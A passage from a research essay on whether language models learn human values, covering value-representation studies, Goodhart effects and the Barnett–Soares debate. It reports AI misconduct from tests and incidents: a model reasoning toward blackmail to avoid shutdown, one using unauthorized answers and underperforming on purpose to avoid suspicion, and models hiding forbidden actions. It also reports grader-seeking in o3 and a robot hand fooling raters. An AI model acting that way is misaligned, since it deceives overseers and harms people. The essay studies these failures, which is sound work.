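|---|---|---|
| The decision does not change the things that determine its utility | Holds in pretraining | Fails, because drinks and advice affect him |
| The utility function is known | Holds, since it is the loss with its sign reversed | Fails, because his values are what we want to find out |
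| The best decision depends on the environment | Holds | Holds |
| Regret is low after every intervention in the set, and the agent knows which one took place | Untested | Untested |

The last row matters most for language models. Pretraining rewards accuracy on text from much the same sources as the training data, and Richens and Everitt point out that even complete knowledge of how often things occur together does not generally reveal which causes which. Stories about people who changed their minds or gave up drinking give a model some evidence about interventions, but having some evidence is far from achieving low regret after every intervention.

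The theorem also takes the variables as given. If they are molecules, the agent must have learned a causal model of molecules, as in Wentworth's simulation. If one variable is what the man would endorse on reflection and another is his willpower, a robust agent must know what he'd do if a pill doubled his willpower. That knowledge would distinguish the man who can't resist wine from the man who can't resist coffee, even though they now behave the same way. But before willpower can be a variable, somebody must decide which of the man's actions show a lack of it.

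The proof shows that the agent has "learned" a causal model only in the sense that an outside observer could reconstruct the model from the agent's decisions. A gigantic table listing the right decision for every intervention would meet this standard, so the theorem guarantees Harding's first condition but not the other two.

### Predicting people in some other way

Charlie Steiner, another alignment researcher, used to think that the right kind of model of people would learn human values automatically if it were trained for accuracy. He came to doubt that such a model exists. A model that assumes people are perfectly rational implies that those who buy lottery tickets or don't wear seat belts are getting something they value. To avoid this, the model has to allow for laziness, bias and forgetfulness. But he suspects that a model flexible enough to do this could also predict people without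 representing them as humans do, in terms of what they believe and want.

Steiner's point is about what such a model can do, and it leaves open what the model will tend to do. He notes that large neural networks can memorize their training data but often learn rules that work on new data. The orbit experiments showed that a network's design can make it more likely to represent orbits as ellipses or in terms of forces, and something could similarly make a language model more likely to represent people's beliefs and desires.

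The training text is the best reason to expect a language model to represent values. A Martian physicist who predicted people's movements from physics alone could ignore all talk of wanting, but a language model loses accuracy whenever it fails to predict the words "because she wanted to". People often explain each other's behavior this way in writing, so a model has to learn how such explanations go. It would be inefficient not to use them to predict what people do as well. This makes language models much less like the Martian than a network trained on video of people's movements would be. However, predicting that a narrator will attribute a character's drinking to loneliness is a different task from working out why the character drinks, and a model could be better at the first.

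Steiner considered penalizing models during training if they don't represent people as we do. He expected the penalty to be too complicated to write by hand. Developers would then have to learn it from data, and would face the same problem again.

### Too many abstractions

In his other objection, Steiner grants that natural abstractions exist, but argues that people have many concepts that they call values and use them in different contexts. If one of these concepts is natural, the others probably are too, and there may even be no sharp boundaries between them. This weakens the hope that people and models would share one concept of human values, which a developer could pick out with little risk of getting the wrong one. He concludes that the structure of the world would spare her most of the work, but a significant part would remain, and she would have to define what she wants carefully.

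For example, a capable model would have reason to learn what the man in the bar chooses, what he says he values, and what he would endorse on reflection. His choices are a good summary of him for the person who stocks the bar, and his stated values are a good summary for a friend who wants to avoid an argument. What he would endorse on reflection might help predict his life ten years from now.

One reply is that some abstractions are more natural than others, and the most natural is a minimal concept containing whatever the different concepts of value have in common. Its proponent guesses that an AI system could pursue this minimal concept without catastrophe. That may be true, because people's choices, statements and reflective judgments all count heavily against human extinction. But another reader asked what else such a model would be good for, and other uses are hard to find. The minimal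 concept includes the man's morning coffee and perhaps his friends' company, but it doesn't determine whether to pour the wine.

If Wentworth is right that abstractions are discrete, and the model has learned the one a developer wants, she could at least select it with a modest number of examples. The candidate abstractions would have to give different results on those examples. If the man chooses coffee on a thousand mornings, says he likes it and would endorse the choice on reflection, those mornings do not distinguish his considered values from his habits.

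## Values or value talk: what language models pick up

If a model learns something other than people's considered values, it will most likely learn value talk, meaning what people say and write about what is good or important, including their mistakes and pretenses. Training text is full of value talk, so learning it clearly helps a model predict that text. *[ASoT] Some thoughts on human abstractions*, an essay from an online alignment forum, uses the example of trees to argue that learning anything deeper helps much less.

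### The argument from fake trees

Suppose a system predicts what a camera will record, and the camera films a woman looking at objects and saying which are trees. She goes by leaves, bark and general shape, in a way she couldn't fully describe. If she does this often, the system can predict her better by modeling how she decides.

She can be fooled, though. Suppose she calls 100 objects trees, and two are plastic. A system that models how she decides predicts all 100 verdicts correctly. A system that models only which objects are real trees gets 98 right, because it predicts that she will reject the plastic ones. A system that models both also gets all 100 right, so adding a model of which trees are real doesn't improve on the first system's score.

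The woman is trying to pick out trees, not things that look like trees. She would welcome some ways to improve, such as studying a biology textbook. We might define a real tree as whatever she would call a tree after all the study she would endorse. The essay points out that such study might never settle on an answer, settle on the wrong one, or take far too long. Even if it has a definite end, her verdict at that point would help little in predicting what she'll say this afternoon.

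The same holds for "good." Flattery, attractive packaging or missing information can fool people about what is good, and a model that predicts their verdicts has to reproduce these mistakes. The essay's author once hoped that language models would learn human values from all the text people had written, but came to think that they mainly learn how people judge. An AI system that sought favorable verdicts could then earn them by fooling the judges. In a well-known experiment, a simulated robot hand was trained with human feedback to grasp a ball. It instead moved between the ball and the camera, and the raters approved because it looked like a grasp.

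One commenter thought the problem would go away once models act in the world under human supervision, because a model has to know which things are trees to win approval for cutting one down. The author replied that the supervisor would still judge by appearances and could mistake a papier-mâché tree for a real one.

The essay leaves some room for optimism, because a system may need the concept of a real tree to make its predictions. Real trees drop their leaves and fall over in storms, and the camera will record this whatever the woman thinks. This argument is weaker for values. If the man in the bar would endorse drinking less, the only evidence of this is in what he says and does, and there may be little of it if he has never thought it through.

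### People who correct themselves

The argument is weaker for text than for the woman at the camera, because people write down much more than their first judgments. Customers update their reviews when the product breaks, and newspapers print corrections. The training data probably includes the biology textbook too. A novelist may reveal to readers that a suitor is a fraud three chapters before the heroine finds out, and a model has to distinguish what she believes from what is true in the story to predict those chapters.

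Suppose that the woman touches one of the plastic trees the next day, notices her mistake and writes about it. A model that had picked up on the unusually shiny leaves could have predicted this correction, while one that had only learned to predict her first verdicts could not. If nobody ever finds out that the other tree is plastic, getting it right does not improve a model's predictions. Pretraining therefore rewards a model for recognizing people's mistakes to the extent that people eventually notice those mistakes and write about them.

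The training text describes people who gave up drinking, apologized to a sister or left a political party, often with an account of what changed their minds. A model that predicts such passages well has learned a good deal about how people reconsider. Since people arrive at their considered values by reconsidering, the model has also learned something about those values.

But anyone can check whether a tree is real by cutting it open. People who discover that a tree is plastic rarely decide later that it was real after all, but they do go back and forth about values. The man may conclude this year that the wine was a mistake, then decide next year that he was wrong to regret it. Memoirs about joining a church and memoirs about leaving one both describe how the author saw through an error. To predict these stories, a model has to learn both kinds and who tends to write each, but it doesn't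 have to learn which changes were improvements. In a reply to another comment, the essay's author distinguishes between ways of drifting that we would endorse and ways that we would not, but how often a change appears in text doesn't show which kind it is.

Training also rewards a model only for predicting the corrections people actually made. A model trained only on text from before 1700 would see many second thoughts about lying but few about slavery. It might learn how people reconsider well enough to carry the process further than they did, but its training would not have rewarded those further steps. Some corrections are also value talk themselves, such as an apology that an employer demanded.

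### What would tell the two apart

A model that had learned only value talk would know which words and opinions go together. Researchers can check for more than this in several ways:

- **Carrying over.** If a model has learned what courage is, it should recognize courage in a story that never mentions it, and in a decision between two courses of action.
- **Effect on choices.** Changing the internal state that seems to stand for courage should change the model's choices accordingly. This tests whether the model uses the state, which is one of the conditions for representation.
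- **Coming apart.** The man has always had his wine in the company of his friends. A model that understood what he cares about should have a sensible guess about an evening when the friends meet in a café that serves no wine.

A model could pass all these tests without having learned anything about considered values, because it could learn to pass from what people write about cases and decisions. Failure would be more informative, at least if people pass the same tests.

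The choice of model also matters. If the researchers used a post-trained model, its results, good or bad, may be due largely to post-training rather than to learning to predict.

### Schwartz's circle and the questionnaires

Most of the studies take their list of values from a theory the psychologist Shalom Schwartz published in 1992. According to the theory, people across cultures recognize the same basic values, such as security, tradition, achievement and benevolence, but differ in how important they find each one. The original list has ten values and a later one has 19. Schwartz arranged the values in a circle, where neighbors like self-direction and stimulation are easy to pursue together and opposites like self-direction and conformity tend to conflict. Among the broader groups of values, openness to change is opposite conservation, and self-enhancement (power and achievement) is opposite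 self-transcendence (concern for others).

The evidence for the circle comes largely from questionnaires. *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?* (Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues, 2025) uses answers from 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups. When values that people rate similarly are placed close together, the 19 values form a rough circle in the expected order. A model that reproduces this circle has therefore matched what people say they value.

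Rozen and colleagues gave a 57-item version of the questionnaire to six post-trained models, 300 times with each type of prompt. With only the standard instructions, the answers did not form a human-like circle. GPT-4 ranked following rules first and caring for those close to you 18th, while people rank following rules 16th and caring for those close to them first. The researchers then told the models to answer as a person who holds one value, such as "obeying all rules and laws," and varied the value from run to run. The mismatch with the human circle, measured as a sum of squared distances, fell from 0.92 to 0.23 for GPT-4 and from 0.87 to 0.11 for Gemini 1.0 Pro. In nearly all the models, the other values scored lower the farther they were from the named one on the circle.

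These models have evidently learned how people's stated values correlate, and they could easily have learned this from value talk. A model trained on many people's descriptions of themselves will learn that those who praise obedience also tend to praise tradition, whether or not it learns how these people behave.

In a much larger survey, *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for the models' own values by putting 242 questions from the World Values Survey to 106 models, both base and post-trained. They repeated each question in 625 described situations, converted the answers into scores for Schwartz's ten values, and compared these with the scores of about 95,000 people. The models formed a tight cluster at the edge of the human range. The two most distant countries were 0.484 apart, and most models were farther than that from even the closest country. The researchers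 also identified five types of people among the respondents. Nine of twelve leading commercial models most resembled the rarest type, which puts stimulation, power and self-direction first and makes up 10.5 percent of respondents.

Post-training made the answers more uniform. It also moved the Qwen models' answers toward the human average, but moved the early Llama models' answers in a quite different direction. The situations described also affected the answers. For example, mentioning social norms significantly shifted eight of the ten values.

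The survey shows little about whether models have learned human values, because it asked for the models' own answers. A novelist with narrow tastes can still write convincing characters who don't share them, and Rozen and colleagues found something similar when they told models whom to answer as. The narrow cluster is a good reason not to treat a model's default answers as a population's, as Zhang, Chen and colleagues also conclude. But value talk alone could produce all of these answers, since the models only had to fill in a questionnaire.

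### From value words to stories and decisions

In *BACH-V*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested whether values carry over from abstract descriptions to concrete cases. They used six small post-trained models and ten values, including patriotism, equality, courage, curiosity and rest. For each value, they generated 400 sentences about it and 400 about other things, and had a language model explain each one in up to 80 words. GPT-4o then scored each word of the explanations from 0 to 6 by how strongly it evoked the value. The researchers trained linear probes to predict these scores from a model's internal activity, so the probes learned only from general remarks about values.

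They then applied the probes to stories. In one, children find a hidden diary in an attic and spend hours deciphering it, which shows curiosity without using the word. In all six models, each value's probe responded more strongly to stories about that value than to other stories. Each probe also responded to its value when the models reasoned about decisions.

The stories are good evidence that the probes detected more than the value's name. But GPT-4o's scores measure association, and a story about a hidden diary shares many associations with a discussion of curiosity. The test on reasoning is weaker because the researchers asked the models to analyze each situation "only from the perspective of human-value." This encourages the models to name the values involved, which makes their output much like the text used to train the probes.

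For the steering test, they added the probe's direction to the model's internal activity:

x → x + α · k · w

Here x is the activity at one layer, w is the probe's direction, k is a scaling factor and α sets the strength of the steering. A positive α was meant to make the value more prominent, and it did make the models more likely to judge an ambiguous story relevant to the value and to choose the option that expressed it. In one case, a student's foreign friend wants to discuss a political conflict between their countries. A Llama model chose to discuss it openly without steering, but when steered strongly toward patriotism, it chose to move the conversation to common ground and the good sides of the student's own country.

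Steering did not visibly change the models' judgments of whether an abstract description was relevant to a value, at any strength. Zhang, Kang and colleagues suggest that abstract values may serve as stable anchors in the model, though they also consider that steering's effect on these descriptions may be too small to notice.

The second explanation seems more likely. The models were already nearly certain about the abstract descriptions, whereas the researchers had removed the stories and decisions about which the models were nearly certain. If steering adds 1 to the log odds of a "yes," a probability of 50 percent rises to 73 percent, but a probability of 99.9 percent rises only to 99.96 percent. Steering could therefore have changed the log odds equally in both cases but noticeably changed the probabilities only for the stories and decisions.

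Some of the steered answers look like word association. One story states that a scientist persisted because of her ego, not courage. Without steering, Qwen3-8B answered that the story was not related to courage. With steering, it answered that it was, because the story contrasts courage with ego. In another story, con artists steal jewels with flawless teamwork out of "mutual greed, not goodwill," and steering changed the model's answer on whether the story relates to cooperation from no to yes. The model only had to judge whether a text relates to a value, and making the word for that value more prominent is enough to change the answer.

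The decisions are harder to explain as value talk, since the model had to pick a course of action. But the options sometimes contained words for the value being tested. In a restaurant story meant to test satiety, one option was to decline dessert "since you're already satiated." The Llama model's answers to this story also paired the letter for accepting the dessert with the text for declining it. Value talk could therefore account for the stories and perhaps for part of the shift in decisions. Because all six models were post-trained, the experiment also can't distinguish what they learned through prediction from what they learned later.

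Stronger evidence that models learn more than value words comes from base models. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, took 66 values from the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. They trained separate copies of four base models to follow one value each, using 49 of the values, and measured how this changed the models' adherence to all 66 in 11,188 scenarios where two values conflict. If a model followed a value in a share a of the scenarios before training and a larger share a′ afterward, the effect was

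G = (a′ − a) / (1 − a)

For example, if training a model to be patient raises its honesty from 60 to 80 percent, G is 0.2/0.4 = 0.5, which means the training closed half of the gap to 100 percent.

The researchers then asked what predicts which values rise together. Similarity in how people describe the values barely predicted this, with a rank correlation of only 0.05. Comparing the models' internal activity before this training worked much better. For each value, they took the difference in activity between answers that supported it and answers that opposed it, and the best methods of this kind reached a correlation of 0.45. The highest possible score for any such measure of similarity was about 0.89.

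The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a separate, smaller language model measured the similarity of the descriptions. But that small model also predicted much better when it compared examples of behavior instead of descriptions. So the base models seem to have learned how values work in particular situations, which a list of definitions would not have taught them. Value talk can't produce this result if it means only words that go together, but it could if it includes stories and arguments, which also show how an honest or loyal person acts. The experiment tested which of a model's behaviors change together, so it doesn't show whether the model can distinguish what people would endorse from what they do.

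### The circle inside the network

In *Steering Geometry*, Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026) looked for Schwartz's circle in the internal activity of language models. They used 20 values and about 26,000 questions, each with one answer that expresses a value and one neutral answer. Nearly all the questions came from arguments about public issues, and crowdworkers had labeled each argument with the values behind it.

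The simplest method takes the average activity for the answers that express a value and subtracts the average activity for the neutral ones. The result is a direction for that value, which researchers can also use for steering. If the 20 values lie evenly on a circle, neighbors are 18 degrees apart, and the directions for two values that are k steps apart should have a similarity of

T = cos(k · 18°)

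This gives a similarity of 0.95 for neighbors, 0 for values five steps apart and −1 for opposites. Abootorabi and colleagues computed the actual similarities for all 190 pairs of values and correlated their ranking with the predicted ranking. The table shows the fit in a base model, Qwen3.5-9B, and its instruction-tuned version. The last column shows how many percentage points more often the base model chose answers expressing a value when it was steered toward that value.

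| How the researchers obtained the directions | Fit, base model | Fit, instruction-tuned | Effect of steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average difference, after separating the activity into simpler features | 0.51 | 0.33 | +10.0 |
| Average difference | 0.46 | 0.24 | +11.7 |
| Training a direction to produce the right answers | 0.11 | 0.06 | +9.6 |
| Training a direction on preferences between answers | 0.12 | −0.01 | +8.9 |
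| Activity for the value's answers alone, no steering | 0.22 | 0.13 | – |

The trained directions steered the model nearly as well as the others but almost entirely failed to reproduce the circle. This weakens the test of effects on choices, because any direction that tips the model toward the right answers will pass, even if it has nothing to do with how the model represents the value. A better test is whether steering toward one value also has the right effect on the rest. The first two methods did well on this test, since steering toward a value tended to help compatible values and hurt opposing ones. The trained directions affected other values much less predictably.

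With every method, the fit to the circle was worse in the instruction-tuned model. Abootorabi and colleagues describe this as a drift that accompanies post-training but did not test its cause. It may be that a base model has to predict arguments from people with opposing values, so tracking how those values relate helps it. Post-training rewards the answers of one kind of assistant, for which these relations matter less. This would fit Binz and colleagues' finding that post-training makes models slightly worse at predicting people. But Abootorabi and colleagues compared only one pair of models, and other model families may differ.

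Larger base models had a clearer circle. With the average-difference method, the fit rose from 0.25 in a Qwen3.5 model with 0.8 billion weights to 0.46 in the one with 9 billion. But the fit did not simply follow general ability, since the far more capable Gemma-4-31B reached only 0.38.

Value talk could produce most of this agreement. The directions come from arguments, which are people's public justifications, and the circle comes from questionnaires, so the agreement shows that base models have learned how one kind of value talk relates to another. Some of it may also come from the labels. Many arguments were labeled with several values, and if neighboring values often share arguments, that overlap alone will make their directions similar. When the researchers gave priority to arguments with a single label, the best fit in the table fell from 0.51 to 0.31. The baseline without steering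 also fell, from 0.22 to 0.12, so some of the drop may reflect the different selection of arguments. About half of the arguments in this check still had more than one label.

### When a value and its usual signs come apart

In ordinary data, values and their outward signs tend to appear together. Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) separated them in *Deep Value Benchmark*. They showed a model a series of choices that a fictional user had made between two AI assistants, in which a value always went together with a superficial feature. For instance, the user might always prefer an assistant that avoids harm and writes formally to one that puts justice first and writes informally. The test question then swapped the features, so the model had to predict whether the user would choose the informal assistant that avoids harm or the formal one that puts justice first.

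The values came from Schwartz's theory and from a list of moral duties by the philosopher W. D. Ross. Crowdworkers had confirmed that people see these values as deeper than features such as formality. Nine post-trained models from OpenAI, Google and Meta each answered 12,000 such questions. On average, they chose according to the value 30 percent of the time, and every model was below the 50 percent expected by chance. Larger models did slightly worse overall than smaller ones. The rate ranged from 51 percent for tradition to well below 30 percent for some other values.

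It's tempting to read this as a 70 percent error rate, but the questions have no correct answer. Let V be the hypothesis that the user cares about avoiding harm, S the hypothesis that she likes formal language, and D the choices the model has seen. By Bayes' theorem,

P(V | D) / P(S | D) = [P(D | V) / P(D | S)] · [P(V) / P(S)]

Both hypotheses predict every choice in D equally well, so the first factor on the right is 1. The examples therefore leave the odds unchanged, and the model's answer depends only on which hypothesis it initially rated more probable. More examples shouldn't change this. Consistent with that, the models' answers followed the value in 31 percent of cases after the smallest number of examples, and in 30 percent after both 20 and 40.

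The benchmark therefore measures inductive bias, much as the probe of Vafa and colleagues did for orbits. Ashkinaze and colleagues describe the benchmark this way too, and they acknowledge that the value-based choice is not always the reasonable one. For example, someone who has picked the formal assistant 40 times in a row may well like formality.

We also don't know how well people would do at the models' task of working out a user's reasons from her choices alone, because nobody gave it to them. In one check with human participants, the researchers told them which value the user preferred, and the participants picked the matching assistant 91 percent of the time. This confirms that the options express the intended values. Language models also did well when told the values, so they could match a value to an option, but they seldom treated a value as the explanation for someone's choices.

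A model that had learned only value talk would behave like this, since it would have learned what the words mean but not how to use values to explain behavior. But so might a model with a good grasp of values that treated style as a more common reason for choosing an assistant. Two follow-up experiments somewhat weaken the second explanation. When the researchers instructed the models to go by the deeper value, the rate rose only to 33 percent. When they asked the models to reason step by step, it fell to 25 percent, apparently because the models kept mentioning the superficial features in their reasoning. Even with the instruction, though, the models had to work out what the deeper value was, and without human results we can't say how hard that is.

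All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently. None was a base model, so the bias could also come from post-training, in which raters may reward an assistant for picking up a user's stylistic preferences.

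## Getting values from a pretrained model

Step 5 of the inference is that people can extract human values from a good predictor and use them, for instance as the goal of another AI system. The simplest way to try this is to ask a chatbot questions, such as whether it would be wrong to press another glass on the man in the bar. The chatbot will readily produce an answer, which another system could act on. Developers can also train the model on feedback, hoping it will come to act on whatever it has learned about values.

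### GPT-4 as a value function

*Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett, 2023) made a well-known case for asking the model. Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had long warned that it would be hard to specify what people want. In one of Yudkowsky's stories, someone wishes for his mother to be far from a burning building, and a genie could grant the wish by throwing her out of it. Nate Soares, also of MIRI, illustrated the problem with the scene in *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse orders an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. He thought the scene was pretty realistic as fictional depictions of AI go.

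GPT-4 does not make mistakes like these. It usually does what people mean and gives reasonable answers to ethical questions. Barnett concluded that MIRI had overestimated the difficulty of one part of the problem. He distinguished between a model that only understands human values, which might lie or stay silent when asked about them, and a function that people can consult about any outcome. He thought GPT-4 was close to being such a function, with judgment approaching that of an average person. He expected that developers would soon be able to ask a successor whether an outcome was good or bad and use its answers. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about good outcomes.

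Soares replied in the comments that he had never thought it would be hard to get an AI system to understand ethics. Any decent model would say to call an ambulance if Alice is in labor and the car has a flat tire. The hard part, he wrote, is identifying concepts that are still worth pursuing when a powerful system pursues them as far as it can. Answers to ethical dilemmas don't identify such concepts, because two concepts can match in every case that people find easy to judge and differ in other cases. He recalled Yudkowsky's suggestion that an AI system could find out whether its goal was what people value or what they give a thumbs-up to simply by constructing something that looked good to people but wasn't.

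Barnett asked Soares to name something that people could do but models would not be able to do by, say, 2028. He argued that if ordinary people can pick out concepts worth pursuing, GPT-4 nearly can too. Soares answered that ordinary people can't, at least not in a form one could give a superintelligent system. Careful people might manage it indirectly, by telling the system to work out what they would want on reflection. But he would want the system to consult careful people themselves, since small flaws in a model's picture of how people reflect could add up to large differences in the result. He predicted that a model trained only on text from before 1990 would not come up with an idea like coherent extrapolated volition when asked what superintelligent machines should do.

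Another commenter thought that Barnett and MIRI meant different things by "human values". Barnett meant roughly what people say when asked about their values or given a case to judge, which anyone can learn by asking GPT-4 or a passerby. MIRI meant the idealized extrapolation, and working that out would take new moral ideas that might be as hard to find as new scientific ones. Barnett partly agreed, but replied that Yudkowsky himself had advised first building limited systems for tasks such as curing cancer without killing the patients. He added that in 2015 MIRI had still considered it hard to describe a safe way to carry out such tasks, and that GPT-4 was considerable progress on that problem.

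Barnett seems right about limited tasks. The bar owner could ask GPT-4 whether to offer free wine to a customer who is trying to quit, and get a sensible answer. Barnett's argument is weaker for the man's considered values, because a sensible general answer doesn't tell her whether this man is really trying to quit. One participant in a similar online discussion also pointed out a problem with asking at all. A language model learns to predict text, so it may repeat the prevailing theory of what people value, even if it has learned enough about them to give a more accurate answer.

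### Knowing without caring

Barnett offered to bet that models would soon tell good outcomes from bad about as reliably as people do, and later models have largely supported his prediction. Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, called most current language models "pretty well aligned". He thought that choosing between the extrapolated volition of Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model from 2024, and that of a median human would be a close call, and that he would probably pick Claude. This is one researcher's impression of two things nobody can observe, and he remained very worried about future models. Still, it concerns the sense of "values" in which Soares had expected the most trouble.

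The failures of recent models look quite different from those of the broom and the genie. In a fictional scenario that Anthropic uses for testing, an AI system learns that the engineer about to shut it down is having an affair. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) quotes a model that noted in its reasoning that using the affair "could be considered blackmail" and then argued that its goal was important enough to justify doing so. Some models have also tried to hide what they did, which requires a fairly good idea of what people would object to. Another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos, gained unauthorized access to the correct answers for a task and handed in a deliberately worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude and other systems have directed cyber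 exploits at real people and have tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take.

These cases support the reply that knowing human values is different from caring about them, which Barnett had accepted from the start. The AI researcher Beren Millidge finds the word "caring" unhelpful because it reminds him of the debates over whether language models "truly" understand, in which nobody can name a test that would settle the matter. He would prefer to talk about reward functions and behavior, and to ask how a system that cared about people's values would act differently in a given situation from one that only imitated caring. This is good advice, but Millidge concedes that it fails for deception, where a system behaves well while that serves another goal. To detect this, researchers would have to look inside the system for whatever it uses to rate outcomes.

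If a second system used the language model's verdicts as its goal, the model would have to give accurate verdicts but wouldn't have to care about anything. Someone would still have to get the second system to pursue that goal, which Soares considers by far the larger part of the alignment problem. Even if this worked perfectly, the second system would look for the options that the model rated highest, and those ratings are the most likely to be too high.

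### Picking the best of a thousand plans

Suppose a system asks a language model to score 1,000 plans and carries out the one with the highest score. Each plan has a true value V, meaning how good people would think it was if they reflected fully. The model's score S also contains an error E:

S = V + E

Suppose V and E are independent and normally distributed, with means of zero and standard deviations of 1 and 0.5. The scores then have a standard deviation of √(1 + 0.25) = 1.118, and their correlation with true value is 1/1.118 = 0.89, which would make this a very good judge by most standards.

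The highest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution is 3.24 on average, so the winning plan scores about 3.24 × 1.118 = 3.6. On average, true value makes up 1/1.25 = 80 percent of any score, so the plan is worth about 2.9. The other 0.7 is error, because selecting for high scores also selects plans that the model overrates. Even a perfect judge would have found a plan worth only 3.24 on average. Searching more plans still helps, since the best of a million scores about 5.4 and is worth about 4.3.

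This reassuring result depends on how the errors are distributed. A plan could score 5 by having a true value of 4 and an error of 1, or a true value of 1 and an error of 4. If the errors are normally distributed, the first combination is about six billion times as likely as the second, because an error of 4 is eight standard deviations from the average. So a plan with a very high score is nearly always very good.

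Now suppose the errors are heavy-tailed, which means that extreme errors are still rare but far more common than under a normal distribution. For example, they could follow Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, scaled to keep their standard deviation at 0.5. The correlation between score and true value is still 0.89, but the plan with an error of 4 is now about eleven times as likely as the plan with a true value of 4. In half of all searches through a million plans, the winner scores more than 34, but its true value averages about 0.1, hardly better than that of a plan picked at random.

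Such errors might arise if a plan's description happens to contain wording that misleads the model completely, as tiny changes to a picture of an apple have led image classifiers to label it a toaster. Nobody would come across such a plan among the few that people normally consider, but a search through millions might find it. One way to understand Soares's objection is that a strong search depends on the model's most extreme errors, while its good verdicts on everyday dilemmas are evidence only about its typical ones.

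Developers who train a model on a learned reward function often try to limit the damage by penalizing the model for moving away from the base model. They measure the distance by the KL divergence,

D = Σ q(x) · ln(q(x) / p(x)), with the sum running over the possible answers x

where p(x) is the probability that the base model gives an answer x and q(x) is its probability after training. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that this works when the errors in the reward are light-tailed. As developers relax the penalty, the best policy becomes as useful as they like. When the errors are heavy-tailed, some policies achieve arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the base model.

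The t distribution from the example shows how this can happen. About one answer in a billion has an error of 300 or more. If training raises the share of these answers to one in a hundred and changes nothing else, the divergence is only about 0.15 nats, but the average reward rises by at least 3. The answers that earn the extra reward are no better than average, so the people using the model gain nothing. The penalty can't prevent this because even rarer answers have much larger errors and add only slightly to the divergence.

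Kwa and colleagues also measured the errors of reward models and found them consistent with light tails. They warn that future sources of reward may differ, since heavy-tailed distributions are common in the real world. For now, the evidence fits Barnett's more modest claim. A model's judgments are probably good enough for choosing among a few sensible plans, but we have much less reason to trust them as a target for a system that can search through every possible plan.

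### Wentworth's window

Wentworth thought that a predictive model would probably represent values in a simple form, and considered how a developer might get the model to use that representation without having to find it first. The developer would train the model on data about what people want, such as ratings of answers. Ratings only approximate values, because they record what raters approved of. But if the model already has a concept of what is good, using it would be an easy way to predict most of the ratings. The model might then learn to use that concept and never learn to predict the raters instead, even though doing so would be slightly more accurate.

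For this to work, the data must be good enough to point to values but too poor to reveal how the developer collected the data. Wentworth warned that such data may not exist. He gave the approach a 10 to 20 percent chance of success if the model represents values simply, and about 10 percent overall in the short term.

A calculation with invented numbers shows what the size of this window depends on. Imagine a learner that updates by Bayes' theorem and initially considers it a million times as likely that raters reward what is good as that they reward what looks good to them. This head start is worth about 20 bits. In fact the raters reward what looks good, but the two hypotheses make different predictions only when something fools them, say in one comparison out of 1,000. If raters also press the wrong button in a share ε of all comparisons, each comparison in which something fools them reduces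 the head start by an average of

(1 − 2ε) · log₂((1 − ε) / ε) bits

When raters press the wrong button 5 percent of the time, this is 3.8 bits, and the head start is gone after about 5,200 comparisons. At 30 percent, it is 0.49 bits, and the head start lasts for about 41,000 comparisons. The head start lasts longer with careless raters because the learner can mistake the telling cases for rater errors.

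Carelessness also makes values harder to identify. Suppose the learner starts out thinking that the raters are equally likely to be rewarding goodness or politeness, and suppose the good answer and the polite answer differ in one comparison out of ten. The learner needs about 26 comparisons from careful raters, or about 200 from careless ones, to consider politeness a thousand times less likely than goodness. The window in this example is therefore wide, from a few hundred comparisons to tens of thousands, but a developer with millions of ratings would still exceed it.

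The million-to-one head start is the most doubtful of these assumptions. As the example of the plastic trees suggested, pretraining rewards a model for predicting how people judge, including their mistakes. "What raters approve of" may therefore be as natural a concept for the model as "what is good". If so, the window closes almost as soon as something fools the raters.

### Siding with the grader

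In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model does what its users and developers want or what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores a model's answers during reinforcement learning. Both aims usually lead to the same behavior, so good behavior doesn't show which aim a model has, just as the man's orders don't show which reward function he has.

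To separate the aims, the researchers changed what a model believed. They trained two copies of it on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one set of documents, OpenAI's grader prefers a certain programming style and users prefer the opposite style. In the other set the preferences are reversed. The documents never describe how AI models behave, so the copies can't simply imitate them. If R₁ is how often the first copy uses the style, and R₂ how often the second copy does, the researchers compute

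Δ = ln(R₁ / (1 − R₁)) − ln(R₂ / (1 − R₂))

A positive Δ means that the model sides with its grader. The documents have to give two parties opposing preferences because, in preliminary tests, models that learned what one party wanted attributed the same preference to the others. The researchers didn't state the preferences in the prompt, which would have been easier, because models can recognize that as a test. One model wrote that it should side with the users because graders would reward that. The researchers also tried their method on three models, each trained to please a different party: a grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party each time.

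They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run, which was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model has promised to be honest and can complete its work only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often it broke the promise, with Δ calculated from the rates.

| Stage of training | Grader rewards completing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task completed | Δ |
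|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late version was extremely honest when it believed that its grader rewarded honesty, even though the company's leadership supposedly wanted the opposite. Further training had made its honesty depend much more on what it thought would earn reward, rather than simply making it less honest. Across 14 programming evaluations, its tendency to side with the grader also grew on average, although the strength of the trend varied. When the documents described a conflict between users and leadership, the model's leanings changed comparatively little.

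These results suggest that long training can take a model past the upper edge of Wentworth's window. Højmark and colleagues expect any capable model to have separate concepts of its user, its developer and its grader, and the late version of o3 evidently relied a good deal on its concept of the grader. But a grader is probably easiest to figure out in programming tasks, where it often just runs a set of tests, and human raters are less predictable. The experiment also provides little evidence about training meant to teach values, because no one was trying to teach these versions any.

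Adding more varied examples may not solve the problem. Developers can usually correct a wrong goal by including examples in which it leads to bad scores, but a model whose goal is its grader's approval gets good scores on every example if it predicts the grader correctly.

### Training that carried over

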